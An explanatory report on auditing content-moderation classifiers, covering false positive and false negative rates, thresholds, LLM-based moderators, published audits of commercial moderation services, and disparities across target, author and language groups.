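# Continuous public auditing of content-moderation classifiers across groups

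## What is a continuous public audit of a moderation classifier?

Social media companies receive far more posts than people could read, so they use software to decide which posts to remove, hide or send to a human reviewer. A moderation classifier is the part of that software that scores or labels a post as violating a rule, such as one against hate speech or fraud. Every classifier makes mistakes, so some acceptable posts come down (over-moderation) and some violating posts stay up (under-moderation). These mistakes often fall more heavily on some groups than on others. An audit estimates how often the mistakes happen by comparing the classifier's decisions with labels from people who know the rule and have read the posts. The audit is public if the auditor publishes the method and results, and continuous if the auditor repeats it on a schedule and whenever the system changes.

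"Group" can mean the people a post is about (the target group), the people its author belongs to (the author group) or the people who speak its language (the language group). If a teenager writes a post in Welsh about pensioners, the target group is pensioners, the author group is teenagers and the language group is Welsh speakers. A disparity is a difference in an error measure between groups.

Automated moderation is old. A 2026 post by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, traces it from spam filters and keyword lists to Facebook's use of AI against extremist content, which the company described as "fairly recent" in 2017. When the pandemic suddenly left platforms with fewer human reviewers in 2020, they relied more on software. EFF argued then that the change should be temporary, and now treats it as permanent. It also acknowledges automation's main benefit,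 which is that it can spare badly paid workers from looking at horrific material all day.

### From a post to a score to an action

Traditionally, a company builds a classifier by writing a policy, having annotators label thousands of posts under it, and training a model until its outputs match the labels. The model then gives each new post a score, for example between 0 and 1, for how likely it is to violate the policy. The company picks a threshold and treats posts that score above it as violating. With a threshold of 0.9, a post that scores 0.93 counts as violating and one that scores 0.88 does not. A lower threshold catches more violations but also flags more acceptable posts.

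Real systems usually have more than one outcome. Meta's *How We Review Content* (2020) described a system that removed content when it was "near-certain" of a violation and queued content for human review when it was less sure. Winder, Marsden and Rotundo (2023), in *Automated Content Classification (ACC) Systems*, a report for the British communications regulator Ofcom, found that most of the platforms and vendors they interviewed likewise send a middle band of "unsure" content to people. They also pointed out that a company could easily make its classifier look more accurate by widening that band during testing, since a model that passes every hard case to a human makes few errors of its own.

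Thresholds are also a matter of company policy. In January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, announced that the company's filters would "require much higher confidence before taking down content" (quoted in Kayyali, 2025, *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation*). Such a change can immediately alter the rates of both kinds of error without retraining the model.

Large language models (LLMs) have added another way to build a classifier. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a traditional classifier isn't given the policy and has to infer the rule from labelled examples. An LLM receives the written policy with the post and reasons about how the policy applies to it, so the company can change the rule by editing the text. OpenAI concedes that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still be more accurate, and that the LLM needs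 much more computing. OpenAI therefore runs small, fast classifiers first and gives the LLM only the content they flag, so the LLM never receives posts that they miss.

Moderation classifiers built on large language models still use a threshold. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes work at Meta in which the model gets an instruction, a policy and a piece of content, and returns a probability of violation. Engineers then set a threshold using validation data, which are labelled examples kept out of training. This was harder with models that reason before answering, because the reasoning has usually settled the verdict before the model states it, so the probabilities bunch near 0 and 1. On one task, with the threshold set so that 90 percent of flags were correct, the model caught only 5 percent of the violations.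 That share rose to 59 percent when the prompt had the model give a first decision, answer some narrower questions and then decide again. An auditor who tests such a model is therefore also testing its prompt and threshold.

Rewording a policy can also change individual decisions while barely changing average accuracy. In *Policy-as-Prompt*, Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025) had an LLM, GPT-4o-mini, sort 2,115 user requests from a music platform under differently worded versions of one policy. A version with altered punctuation and a more concise version scored 78.90 and 78.97 percent accuracy, yet they produced different decisions on some of the same requests. GPT-4o-mini is now an old model, but *Case as Judge* (2026) still treats this sensitivity as an obstacle to consistent enforcement and proposes deciding each new post by a vote among labelled precedents instead.

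### Two error rates, and what an average can hide

The false positive rate, the share of acceptable items that the classifier flags, measures over-moderation. The false negative rate, the share of violating items that it does not flag, measures under-moderation. The invented counts below show why an audit has to compute both rates for each group.

| | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
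| Acceptable posts | 8,000 | 800 | 8,800 |
| Acceptable posts flagged | 40 | 56 | 96 |
| Violating posts | 1,000 | 200 | 1,200 |
| Violating posts missed | 50 | 60 | 110 |
| False positive rate | 0.5% | 7.0% | 1.1% |
| False negative rate | 5.0% | 30.0% | 9.2% |
| Accuracy | 99.0% | 88.4% | 97.9% |

Overall accuracy is about 98 percent, but group B accounts for a tenth of the posts and 56 percent of the errors (116 of 206). Its acceptable posts are 14 times as likely to be removed as group A's, and its violating posts are six times as likely to stay up. If group B is a target group, more harmless conversation about its members is removed, and they also see more of the abuse. Using one threshold for everybody does not prevent this if the classifier ranks posts less well for one group than for the other.

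Companies tend to publish a different measure. Meta's *Precision* (2025) defines precision as the share of the content Meta acted on that actually violated a rule. Meta estimates it by relabelling a sample of that content and gives a range with 95 percent confidence. Two people may label the same item, and a third breaks ties. This is a limited audit. It cannot reveal missed violations, because the sample includes only content that Meta acted on. It also does not provide a false positive rate, because it measures errors as a share of the content Meta acted on, not of all acceptable posts.

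A moderation system's error rate can look very different depending on the denominator. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) states that Meta wrongly removed less than 0.1 percent of the hundreds of billions of pieces of content users produced that quarter. For scale, 0.1 percent of 100 billion is 100 million. Precision instead measures the share of Meta's actions that were correct. According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), it was around 91 percent on Facebook and 92 percent on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026, so roughly one action in eleven or twelve was a mistake. Both figures are global averages, which can hide differences between groups. The classifier in the table also has an overall precision of 92 percent, but its precision is 96 percent for group A and 71 percent for group B.

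### The audit cycle

An audit has six steps: define, sample, measure, publish, fix, and measure again. For example, an auditor might suspect that a hate-speech classifier removes too many harmless posts in a minority language.

Before looking at any results, the auditor defines the rule, the groups, the error measures and the size of disparity that will count as a finding. The auditor then collects a sample of acceptable and violating posts in each language, labeled by people who speak it well. Labeling is slow even for a rich company. Liu and colleagues report that new expert reviewers at Meta take a couple of months to train and then produce a few hundred labels a week. The auditor sends each post to the system, compares the answers with the labels, and computes each group's error rates and their uncertainty. Finally, the auditor publishes the counts and the method along with the headline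 result, so that someone else can check them.

The fix is up to the company, since only it can retrain the model, move the threshold or rewrite the policy text. A public remediation record then lists the finding, its cause, what the company changed, who is responsible, and the result of a retest. The retest should use new posts, because a company can correct the classifier's decisions on the old ones without fixing anything else. It should also cover both error rates and all the groups, because a higher threshold would lower the false positive rate in the minority language but also let more abuse through.

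A single test measures how one version of a system performs on one set of posts, and that version may be replaced within a week. Winder and colleagues found in 2023 that companies retrained their models at intervals from an hour to a year, and that the largest platforms put about a thousand new models into use every day. They concluded that monitoring after release is as important as testing before it. For example, Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) discloses that a bug more than doubled the number of false positives for a "very brief period" in the last quarter of 2025. A yearly test would almost certainly have missed the bug, and a test that happened to fall in that period would have made the error rate for the whole year seem much too high.

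Repeating an audit helps only if the measurement method stays the same or the auditor records when it changes. The same Meta report shows the estimated share of adult nudity on Instagram rising from 0.06–0.07 percent to 0.09–0.11 percent. Meta attributes the rise to changes in how it trains reviewers and organises their work, which altered the labels, so the actual amount of nudity may not have changed. Meta also announced in the report that it had begun to use AI for such measurements. If the AI that labels the sample makes the same mistakes as the AI that moderates the posts, the audit will not detect them.

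### Audits, red teams and the people who run them

Red teaming is a related practice that people often confuse with auditing. Palla and colleagues describe it as borrowed from security work, in which testers deliberately attack a system to find its weaknesses. A red team might discover that a classifier misses a certain slur when the writer swaps one letter for a digit, and the company can act on that the same day. But a list of 50 such failures doesn't show how many posts they affect, because the testers searched for failures instead of drawing a sample. An audit can estimate how common an error is, but it is poor at finding rare ones. A random sample of 1,000 posts has about a 1 percent chance of containing a failure that occurs once in 100,000 posts. The two practices can inform each other. For example, after a red team finds a failure, the next audit can measure how often it occurs.

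Four kinds of auditor do this work. The company has the scores, the thresholds and the full stream of posts, but it also has an interest in the result. A paid outside firm gets access by contract, as in the yearly independent audits that the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires of very large platforms. An uninvited researcher can usually run only a black-box audit, which relies solely on the system's inputs and outputs. A regulator may have the legal power to demand data that the company does not want to share.

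### Meta's move to AI moderation in 2026

The need for such audits grew in 2026, when Meta, the largest social media company, began to hand much more of its moderation to AI. Meta (2026) announced in March that over the next few years it would deploy more advanced AI enforcement systems and rely less on outside vendors. It would deploy each system once tests showed it consistently outperformed current methods. Meta reported that in early tests the AI caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as the review teams did, with over 60 percent fewer mistakes. It also said the new systems work in languages spoken by 98 percent of people online, while the old ones covered about 80 languages. People would still make the riskiest decisions, such as those on appeals of disabled accounts. Meta promised to test the systems for bias, but the announcement includes no error rates by language or any other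 group.

By June, AI was already doing about half of Meta's content review, according to an Axios report cited in Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026). Meta aimed to have AI do more than 90 percent of the review work for certain content formats by the end of the year, according to The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026), which drew on the Financial Times.

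In November, Meta employees told The Guardian that the result was a mess. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that they described "skeleton teams", AI that misses nuance, particularly outside English, and wrongful removals that users now find harder to reverse. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026), from the news site bdnews24.com, adds that the monitoring group Repro Uncensored counted 657 takedowns of Meta accounts between January and June 2026, compared with 210 in all of 2025. Employees see things that outsiders cannot, and their complaint about languages is specific enough to test, but none of this evidence gives an error rate. The takedown count includes only cases that reach the group and does not separate wrongful takedowns from justified ones.

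Meta replied that in its latest tests the new systems "on average" made 13 percent fewer mistakes than humans and found 10 percent more violations. The statement doesn't include the human error rate or a breakdown by group. Suppose human reviewers make 1,000 mistakes on a set of posts, 900 in widely spoken languages and 100 in a smaller one, and an AI system makes 870 on the same posts, or 13 percent fewer. If those 870 are split 783 and 87, mistakes fall by 13 percent in both groups. If they are split 700 and 170, mistakes in the smaller language rise by 70 percent. Meta's figure is consistent with both cases, and only error counts for each language would show which is true. In its 2026 recommendations, EFF asks companies for regular checks of this sort, with particular attention to languages that have little training data.

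## What errors have audits found across groups?

Companies rarely publish error rates by group, so most of the evidence comes from outside researchers. They have mainly tested moderation services that any website can rent from companies such as Google, Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI. The customer sends text and receives scores for categories such as hate or insult. Audits repeatedly find that these services flag harmless text because it names a group such as gay people or Muslims, and miss hateful text that contains no slurs or other obvious words. The size of the disparity between groups, and sometimes which group fares worse, depends on the test set and the measure.

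### Early findings on identity terms and dialect

The first studies tested models that researchers could download and inspect. According to *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025), Lucas Dixon and colleagues found in 2018 that such models could wrongly classify the mere mention of a group as abuse. Dixon's team wrote short template sentences that differ only in the identity word, so a tester can compare the scores of "Being gay is great" and "Being straight is great".

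Training data explain much of this. In a hate-speech dataset, most posts that mention a persecuted group attack it, so a model learns to treat the group's name as a sign of hate speech. HateXplain, a dataset of short posts that later audits used as a test, is an extreme case. Hartmann and colleagues searched it for common identity terms and found that annotators had labelled 85 percent of the matching sentences as hate speech. For terms referring to Muslims, the share was 97 percent.

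In work from 2019 and 2020, Maarten Sap and colleagues found that features of African American English correlated more strongly with hate-speech labels than features of what they called White-aligned English did. This disparity affects the author group, because a harmless post can be removed for how its author writes, whatever the post is about.

In 2021 Paul Röttger and colleagues turned such findings into HateCheck, a set of functional tests. Each test checks one ability, such as understanding a negation, a reclaimed slur (one that members of the insulted group now use themselves) or counter-speech (a post that quotes or mentions hate to condemn it). The downloadable models did poorly on several of these tests and were biased on posts about women, disabled people and immigrants. Perspective, a commercial service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, did better and showed no systematic bias against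 particular target groups, but it still made errors on counter-speech, negation and reclaimed slurs. HateCheck did not cover dialects or implicit hate speech, which demeans a group without using slurs or threats.

### Five commercial services, five million queries

Hartmann and colleagues tested whether commercial services had overcome these known faults. They sent more than five million queries to five services between March and August 2024, so their findings, published in 2025, apply to the 2024 systems. They ran the first two of their three experiments twice, a few months apart, and got consistent results.

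The text came from four English datasets that other researchers had labelled. Civil Comments contains long comments and HateXplain contains short posts, and the hate in both is mostly explicit. The Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) contains real posts with implied stereotypes. ToxiGen consists largely of machine-written implicit hate speech, such as a sentence that ties people's worth to the melanin in their skin. The table gives each service's false positive rate and then its false negative rate, in percent.

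| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5 / 8.1 | 44.2 / 20.0 | 12.9 / 25.1 | 7.2 / 51.9 |
| Google Natural Language | 58.4 / 1.8 | 76.8 / 4.0 | 50.3 / 22.4 | 39.1 / 35.5 |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 20.4 / 28.1 | 61.2 / 10.3 | 32.0 / 42.0 | 16.4 / 63.9 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 17.1 / 25.6 | 41.1 / 8.9 | 9.0 / 53.4 | 5.6 / 33.2 (doubtful) |
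| Perspective | 3.3 / 20.9 | 42.3 / 20.6 | 21.8 / 55.0 | 1.2 / 75.4 |

On HateXplain, every service flagged at least 41 percent of the acceptable posts. On the two datasets of implicit hate, the services mostly erred by missing hateful text, and Perspective missed three quarters of the hateful sentences in ToxiGen. The exception was Google's service, which flagged a lot of both hateful and acceptable text and therefore missed little explicit hate.

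A classifier with a high false negative rate may still be able to tell hateful text from harmless text. Perspective scores a random hateful ToxiGen sentence higher than a random acceptable one about 83 percent of the time (an AUC of about 0.83). A lower threshold would therefore have caught many of the hateful sentences it missed, but it would also have produced more false positives.

The paper's ToxiGen figures for OpenAI's service cannot all be right. Half of the test sentences are hateful, so error rates of 5.6 and 33.2 percent imply an accuracy of about 81 percent, but the paper gives 70.3 percent. *Watching the Watchers* (Hartmann, Oueslati and Staufer, 2024), an earlier paper by the team, reports error rates of 33.2 and 56.0 percent for the same test, which would imply an accuracy of 55 percent. A false positive rate of 5.6 percent and a false negative rate of about 54 percent would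 fit the stated accuracy. If those rates are correct, OpenAI's service was about as weak on implicit hate speech as Amazon's.

### Which groups the errors fell on

The audit covered eight groups: Asian, Black, Latinx, Jewish, Muslim, LGBTQIA+ and disabled people, and women. The main measure for each group was a version of AUC calculated on an equal mix of posts about that group and posts from the whole dataset. A score of 50 percent is no better than chance. On ToxiGen, Google's service scored 41 percent for disabled people, 49 for Jews and 50 for Muslims, but 76 for women. Microsoft's scored 49 percent for LGBTQIA+ people and 71 for women. OpenAI's scores were much more even, ranging from 82 to 93 percent.

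Hartmann and colleagues give only a few error rates for individual groups. The worst are for Google's service, whose false positive rate on ToxiGen reached 99 percent for sentences about Jews and disabled people. Of 400 sentences about Jews, half of them acceptable, it flagged 385, so it flagged at least 185 of the 200 acceptable ones. They also found that the services over-moderated text about Black and LGBTQIA+ people. Most services missed much of the hate aimed at disabled people, and Microsoft's in particular missed hate aimed at Asian and Latinx people.

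The group with the least accurate moderation differs between datasets. OpenAI's service had its lowest AUC for LGBTQIA+ people on Civil Comments (72 percent) and its highest for them on HateXplain (95 percent). On Civil Comments, four of the five services did worse for Black people than for Jews, Muslims or disabled people, so the paper's conclusion that moderation was most accurate for women and next most accurate for Black people does not hold on that dataset. Some samples are also small, such as the 130 comments about Latinx people in Civil Comments.

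### What happens when only the identity term changes

Comparing groups this way assumes that the posts about each group are equally hard to judge. To avoid that assumption, the second experiment swapped group terms inside otherwise identical sentences. Hartmann and colleagues paired 34 terms for marginalised groups with terms for the corresponding dominant group, such as "Muslim" with "Christian". This produced 25,738 sentence pairs from Dixon's templates and 9,190 from HateXplain posts. Averaged over the five services, "Being Muslim is fun" scored 0.42 for toxicity and "Being Christian is fun" scored 0.36. Some terms for marginalised groups scored lower than their counterparts. "Being Asian is fun" scored 0.21, and the same sentence with "White" scored 0.33.

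Terms for LGBTQIA+ people raised the average score on every service and in every sample. The word "gay" had an especially large effect, adding 0.24 on average, compared with 0.05 for "LGBTQ+". An increase of 0.24 is enough to move a harmless sentence from 0.30 to 0.54, past a threshold of 0.5. Amazon's service had the largest gaps, for Muslims and Jews. Those gaps vanished in hateful sentences, probably because the other words had already pushed the score close to its maximum. Terms for women and Black people had fairly small effects, and OpenAI's service was the least affected overall. The experiment doesn't support any conclusion about disabled people, because the templates contain no terms for them and HateXplain supplied only 31 pairs.

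Latinx terms usually lowered the score, which can harm Latinx people as well as help them. Hartmann and colleagues suspect that the training data contain too few examples of abuse against Latinx and Asian people, which would explain both the low scores and the missed hate speech.

### Implicit hate, counter-speech and reclaimed slurs

In the third experiment, the researchers looked for the causes of individual mistakes. They hid words in misclassified sentences, sent the altered sentences back to the service, and calculated how much each word had raised or lowered the score. This took more than a million queries. Words such as "gay" and "jews" pushed acceptable sentences towards a hate label, while pleasant words such as "lucky" and "health" helped hateful sentences pass.

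Two researchers then read 928 false positives and 1,086 false negatives and sorted them by type. Counter-speech made up 6 to 9 percent of each service's false positives. Reclaimed slurs made up 10 percent of OpenAI's, 6 percent of Amazon's and 4 percent of Microsoft's, but none of Google's or Perspective's. Other harmless uses of slurs accounted for 23 percent of Perspective's false positives. Neutral sentences that mentioned a group were 27 percent of Microsoft's false positives but only 6 percent of Perspective's. Implicit hate speech made up 19 to 28 percent of the false negatives. Another 8 to 15 percent referred to the group by an unusual name that the service apparently did not recognise.

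These percentages are shares of the mistakes, not error rates. Counter-speech made up 9 percent of Amazon's false positives, but this does not show what share of all counter-speech Amazon's service flags, because the researchers did not count the counter-speech it did not flag. Functional tests like HateCheck are better suited to measuring that share, since they contain a known number of cases of each type.

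The two readers also questioned some of the datasets' labels. Depending on the service, they judged that 2 to 13 percent of the supposed false positives were hateful and that 7 to 12 percent of the supposed false negatives were harmless. They were unsure about a further 9 to 18 percent. Even excluding the unsure cases, their agreement was only about 0.6 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Part of the measured error therefore comes from the labels, and implicit hate speech is hard for people to judge too.

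### A second audit with a different verdict

In *Watching the AI Watchdogs*, Achara and Chhabra (2025) tested Perspective and the moderation services from OpenAI, Google and Clarifai. They found Google's service the fairest and OpenAI's the least fair. Hartmann and colleagues found nearly the reverse, largely because the two audits compared different things.

Achara and Chhabra took comments from a public Jigsaw dataset whose labels record which identities a comment mentions, not who wrote it. Their study therefore compares target groups, although they present the problem as unfairness to minority users. For each trait they chose one "majority" (male, white, heterosexual or, among disabilities, physical disability) and merged all the other labels into a single minority. Merging comments about Asian, Black, Latino and other groups can hide a disparity that affects only one of them. They also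 collected 1,147 Reddit comments and labelled them as politically left or right.

They then compared the share of comments that each service flagged in the two groups, whether or not the comments broke a rule. For OpenAI's service, the gap was 13.2 percentage points for sexual orientation, 7.4 for gender, 5.1 for ethnicity and 3.3 for disability. Some of each gap could reflect real differences in how abusive the comments were. A second comparison used only comments that another model had rated as negative about the group. This only reduces the problem, because a negative comment can still be acceptable.

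Indiscriminate flagging can also score well on this measure. A classifier that flagged every comment would have a gap of zero, and the study used a coin toss as its benchmark for fairness. Google's service flagged a much larger share of comments than the others did, partly because the researchers counted a comment as unsafe if any of the service's 16 categories, which include politics, finance and religion, scored 0.5 or more. Google's small gaps are therefore consistent with the very high false positive rates in the other audit. When Achara and Chhabra raised the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7, Perspective's gaps shrank and Google's grew.

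The same study tested whether small rewordings change the output. When the researchers translated one sentence of each comment into German and back, the share of comments flagged changed by 1.3 to 6.4 percentage points, depending on the service and dataset. When GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older language model, rewrote the comments instead, the share changed by 5.4 to 31.8 points, with the largest change for OpenAI's service on comments about sexual orientation. These figures are net changes, in which flips in opposite directions cancel out, so more individual decisions could have changed. Most flips went from unsafe to safe. After rewriting, OpenAI's service still flagged only 35 percent of the Reddit comments it had first flagged.

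Some of these rewordings changed a comment's meaning. One turned an insult about a "nasty woman" into praise for a "fierce woman", which a classifier should treat differently. To check how often this happened, the researchers reread 300 harmful comments after rewriting and found that 35 had become harmless. That is too few to explain the largest changes in results, so the services seem to rely heavily on particular offensive words. This fits the finding that they miss hate speech without such words.

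### What improved and what persisted

In their 2024 audit of four of the five services, Hartmann and colleagues concluded that bias about women had mostly gone, while bias about LGBTQ+ people and people of colour remained. For the claim about women, they compared the services with other models in earlier studies, not with earlier versions of the same services, so it is weak evidence that any company reduced this bias. The 2025 paper reaches similar conclusions, but many of its error rates are identical to those in the 2024 paper, so it is not independent confirmation.

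Classifiers may also have become better at handling negation. It was one of Perspective's weaknesses in HateCheck, but in the 2025 audit it accounted for at most 5 percent of any service's mistakes, though this could be because the datasets contain few negations. The evidence that other problems persist is stronger. Identity terms, counter-speech and reclaimed slurs all caused errors in the early studies and again in 2024. Hartmann and colleagues call it surprising that the services' developers had apparently not corrected such well-known biases.

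### Arabic and low-resource languages

Both 2025 audits used only English, and the evidence on other languages is much more limited. The best-known figure from that evidence is that Facebook wrongly removed nonviolent Arabic content 77 percent of the time, which EFF presents as a finding about the company's algorithms for detecting terrorist content. The figure comes from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, disclosed to American authorities. The documents date from late 2020, according to *The Facebook Papers* (2021) by ISD, a group that studies extremism and helped journalists review some of them. News organisations began publishing stories about the documents in October 2021.

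An Associated Press story from that month, published by MPR News as *Facebook's language gaps weaken screening of hate, terrorism* (2021), attributes the 77 percent to human moderators instead. Citing an unnamed internal report, it says that moderators "flag inoffensive Arabic posts as terrorist content 77 percent of the time". It also quotes a document blaming automated filters for "a lot of false positives", but does not connect that remark with the figure. The figure is therefore weak evidence about software in particular.

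The denominator is unclear as well. The 77 percent is probably the share of harmless posts among those that people or software had treated as terrorist content. It is unlikely to be the share of all harmless Arabic posts that Facebook removed, because that would have left little on the site. If Facebook checked 10,000 Arabic posts, 9,900 of them harmless, and removed 100, of which 77 were harmless, the false positive rate would be 0.8 percent of harmless posts. Neither account gives a matching figure for English, so the 77 percent suggests very poor enforcement in Arabic but does not measure a disparity between the two languages.

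The leaked documents also described under-moderation. According to MPR News, Facebook had no bank of slurs and hate-speech terms for Afghanistan, so it could not build filters for the worst violations there. In India, it lacked moderators and filters for Hindi and Bengali. The company also found that nearly half of the Arabic takedowns that users appealed were mistaken. Users tend to appeal removals they think are wrong, so the error rate across all Arabic takedowns was probably lower.

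A later study avoided this problem by examining deleted posts directly. The University of Edinburgh's *Deleted posts on Middle East conflict broke no rules* describes an analysis of 448 Arabic posts about the 2021 violence in Israel and Palestine that Facebook had removed. The researchers concluded that more than half should have stayed up. The result appeared in 2025, four years after the removal decisions.

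More recent work covers languages that have little text for training models. Center for Democracy & Technology's *Content Moderation in the Global South* (2025) compares Maghrebi Arabic, Kiswahili, Tamil and Quechua, using interviews with users, activists and company representatives, among others. Citing that work, EFF says that labelled datasets for Maghrebi Arabic and Kiswahili contain errors and biases, partly because companies hire too few annotators who speak the language. For *Think Outside the Data* (2025), Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha interviewed 22 experts who build tools to detect harmful content in the same four languages. They conclude that the problem has social and political causes as well as scarce data. Such interviews can explain why classifiers fail, but they do not produce error rates that are comparable across languages.

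A classifier can treat a language unequally even when it has plenty of data for that language. Achara and Chhabra cite earlier research by Gianluca Nogara and colleagues, who found that Perspective rated German text as more toxic than text in other languages.

### Do LLM-based moderators make the same mistakes?

The services in these audits are older than the LLM moderators that platforms adopted in 2025 and 2026, though Google's runs on PaLM 2, a large language model from 2023. Google's service had the highest false positive rate of the five on every dataset, and 26 of the 50 words that contributed most to its false positives on ToxiGen were identity terms. So using a large language model did not by itself prevent these errors. However, PaLM 2 is long out of date, and Google's service returns scores for fixed categories, whereas OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes a customer's written policy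 as input.

That difference could matter a great deal, because a company can write a policy that exempts counter-speech and reclaimed slurs, and a model that reads it might avoid some of the most persistent false positives. But the model still has to recognise counter-speech, and a written rule does not help with a dialect or language that the model handles poorly. The 2025 audits do not establish whether current LLM moderators have the same disparities. Auditors could find out by running functional tests on them and comparing their decisions on pairs of sentences with swapped identity terms. They would have to vary the wording of the policy as well as the posts, since either can change a decision.

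### From a benchmark to a live platform

Error rates from a benchmark can be very misleading about how a classifier performs on a platform. In Civil Comments, half of the test comments were toxic, and Amazon's service had a false positive rate of 7.5 percent and a false negative rate of 8.1 percent, so about 92 percent of its flags were correct. If only 1 percent of a platform's posts were toxic and the two error rates stayed the same, only 11 percent of the flags would be correct. The error rates would probably change too, because a benchmark contains many more borderline posts about identity than ordinary traffic does.

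A benchmark also tests only the classifier's score. The customer sets the threshold for a flag and decides whether a flag leads to removal, a warning or human review, so two websites that use the same service can treat the same group differently. The tests consist of isolated pieces of text, whereas a moderator may see the image, the earlier messages or the history between two users. That context often shows whether a slur is an attack or a joke between friends.

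Public benchmarks can also end up in the training data of the systems they are meant to test. Jigsaw reports an AUC of 0.97 to 0.99 for Perspective on its own test data. Hartmann and colleagues measured 0.97 for Perspective on Civil Comments, which Jigsaw had published, but only 0.70 to 0.83 on the other three datasets. In 2024 they suspected that Amazon had trained its service on the same Jigsaw data, because the service did much better on Civil Comments than on the other datasets.

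Both audits compare posts by the group they are about, so they cannot show whether a platform removes harmless posts by Black or gay users more often than those by others. To measure that, an auditor would need to know who wrote each post and what the platform did with it.

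## Which groups, labels and error measures should an audit use?

The two 2025 audits disagreed largely because they made different comparisons. An audit's result depends on which groups the auditor compares, whose labels count as correct, and which formula the auditor uses to measure disparity.

### Target, author and language groups

A classifier can treat target groups equally but author groups unequally. Suppose it wrongly flags 2 percent of acceptable posts about Black people and 2 percent of those about white people. If it treats features of African American English as signs of abuse, it may still wrongly flag 4 percent of acceptable posts by Black authors and 1 percent of those by white authors. Most posts written in a dialect are about subjects other than race, so the first comparison leaves them out.

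*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reports that the models Maarten Sap and colleagues tested in 2019 were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English or its author identified as African American.

Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, kept each post the same and varied only whether its author belonged to the community the slur targets. They took 100 posts for each of three slurs that some Black people, LGBTQIA+ people and women have reclaimed. Six to nine members of the relevant community judged each post twice, saying whether they would want a moderation model to report it if the author belonged to the community and if the author did not. The study then compared the share who said yes with Perspective's score. For the n-word, the average difference was 0.14 with an outside author and 0.42 with a Black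 author. The corresponding figures were 0.30 and 0.31 for the slur against gay people, and 0.22 and 0.18 for the slur against women. HateCheck, which compares target groups, had found no systematic bias in Perspective in 2021. The n-word result rests on only six annotators, recruited through a network for AI researchers, so its exact size is uncertain.

Audits may need to group content by dialect as well as by language. Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026), in *What Majority Labels Hide*, tested sexism detection on YouTube comments in three Arabic dialects. With a simple yes-or-no prompt, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra scored 0.84 on Moroccan comments, 0.78 on Saudi ones and 0.74 on Egyptian ones in Macro-F1, which gives the sexist and non-sexist classes equal weight. A single score for Arabic would have hidden these differences. However, native speakers labelled only comments in their own dialect, so differences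 in how strictly they labelled could explain part of the gap.

Testing one trait at a time can completely hide a disparity. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 10 percent of acceptable posts by Black women and by white men, but 2 percent of those by Black men and by white women. If all four groups write the same number of acceptable posts, the rate is 6 percent for Black people, white people, women and men. Hartmann and colleagues tested eight groups one at a time in their 2025 audit and left combinations of groups to later work. Eight groups form 28 pairs, and each pair needs its own sample of labelled posts, so an auditor usually has to choose a few pairs in advance, based on complaints or earlier findings.

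### Finding out who wrote a post

An outside auditor rarely knows the race, religion or sexuality of a post's author. Guessing from names, photos or writing style introduces errors, and random errors make a disparity look smaller. In 2024, Hartmann and colleagues used a model to guess which group each post in one dataset discussed, and about 78 percent of its guesses were correct. Suppose a model guesses authors' groups with the same accuracy for two groups of equal size, whose true false positive rates are 2 and 8 percent. Then 22 percent of the people in each guessed group belong to the other group, so the auditor measures rates of 3.3 and 6.7 percent, a gap of 3.4 points instead of 6.

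Non-random errors in identifying authors' groups can exaggerate a gap between groups. For example, a model that identifies Black authors by their dialect will mainly find those who write in dialect, and the moderation classifier may flag their posts most often.

Group data are also legally sensitive. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids processing data that reveal a person's ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, health or sexual orientation, unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or certain scientific research. The EU's highest court ruled in 2022 that this includes data that reveal such a trait indirectly, so inferring a person's group from other data does not avoid the rule. The EU's 2024 AI Act made an exception for detecting and correcting bias in high-risk systems, but its list of high-risk uses did not include content moderation. The GDPR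 also limits how much personal data an organisation may collect, and Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026) note in *Audit Me If You Can* that this can conflict with a large audit.

A leaked list of users whom a model has labelled gay could endanger the people the audit is supposed to protect, whether or not the labels are correct. Auditors can more safely ask volunteers to state their own group and share what the platform did to their posts, although people with bad experiences may be more likely to volunteer. Auditors can also classify the dialect of a post instead of the person who wrote it, or ask annotators to imagine different authors, as Chance and colleagues did.

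### Whose label is correct?

To count a classifier's errors, an auditor needs correct labels, and people may disagree about which rule should determine them. A company's policy and the law, for example, may ban different content. To test whether a company applies its own rules equally, an auditor should label posts under the company's policy. But those labels can't show whether the policy itself is unequal. If the policy leaves out a group, a classifier's failure to flag abuse of that group doesn't count as an error. To detect an unequal policy, the auditor needs a second standard, such as the law or a researcher's definition of abuse.

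Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, tested four Chinese LLMs on HateCheck in September 2026. All four models disagreed with HateCheck's label on 26 items. In 24 of them, the models labelled as hate speech abuse of individuals or of targets that HateCheck does not protect, such as "You are human garbage". HateCheck does not count this as hate speech, but a company that bans all personal abuse would want it flagged. When the researchers added HateCheck's written definition to the prompt, one model, Hy4 Preview, missed 13 hateful statements about immigrants that it had caught before. It missed them because the definition does not mention immigration status, but HateCheck's labels treat immigrants as a protected group.

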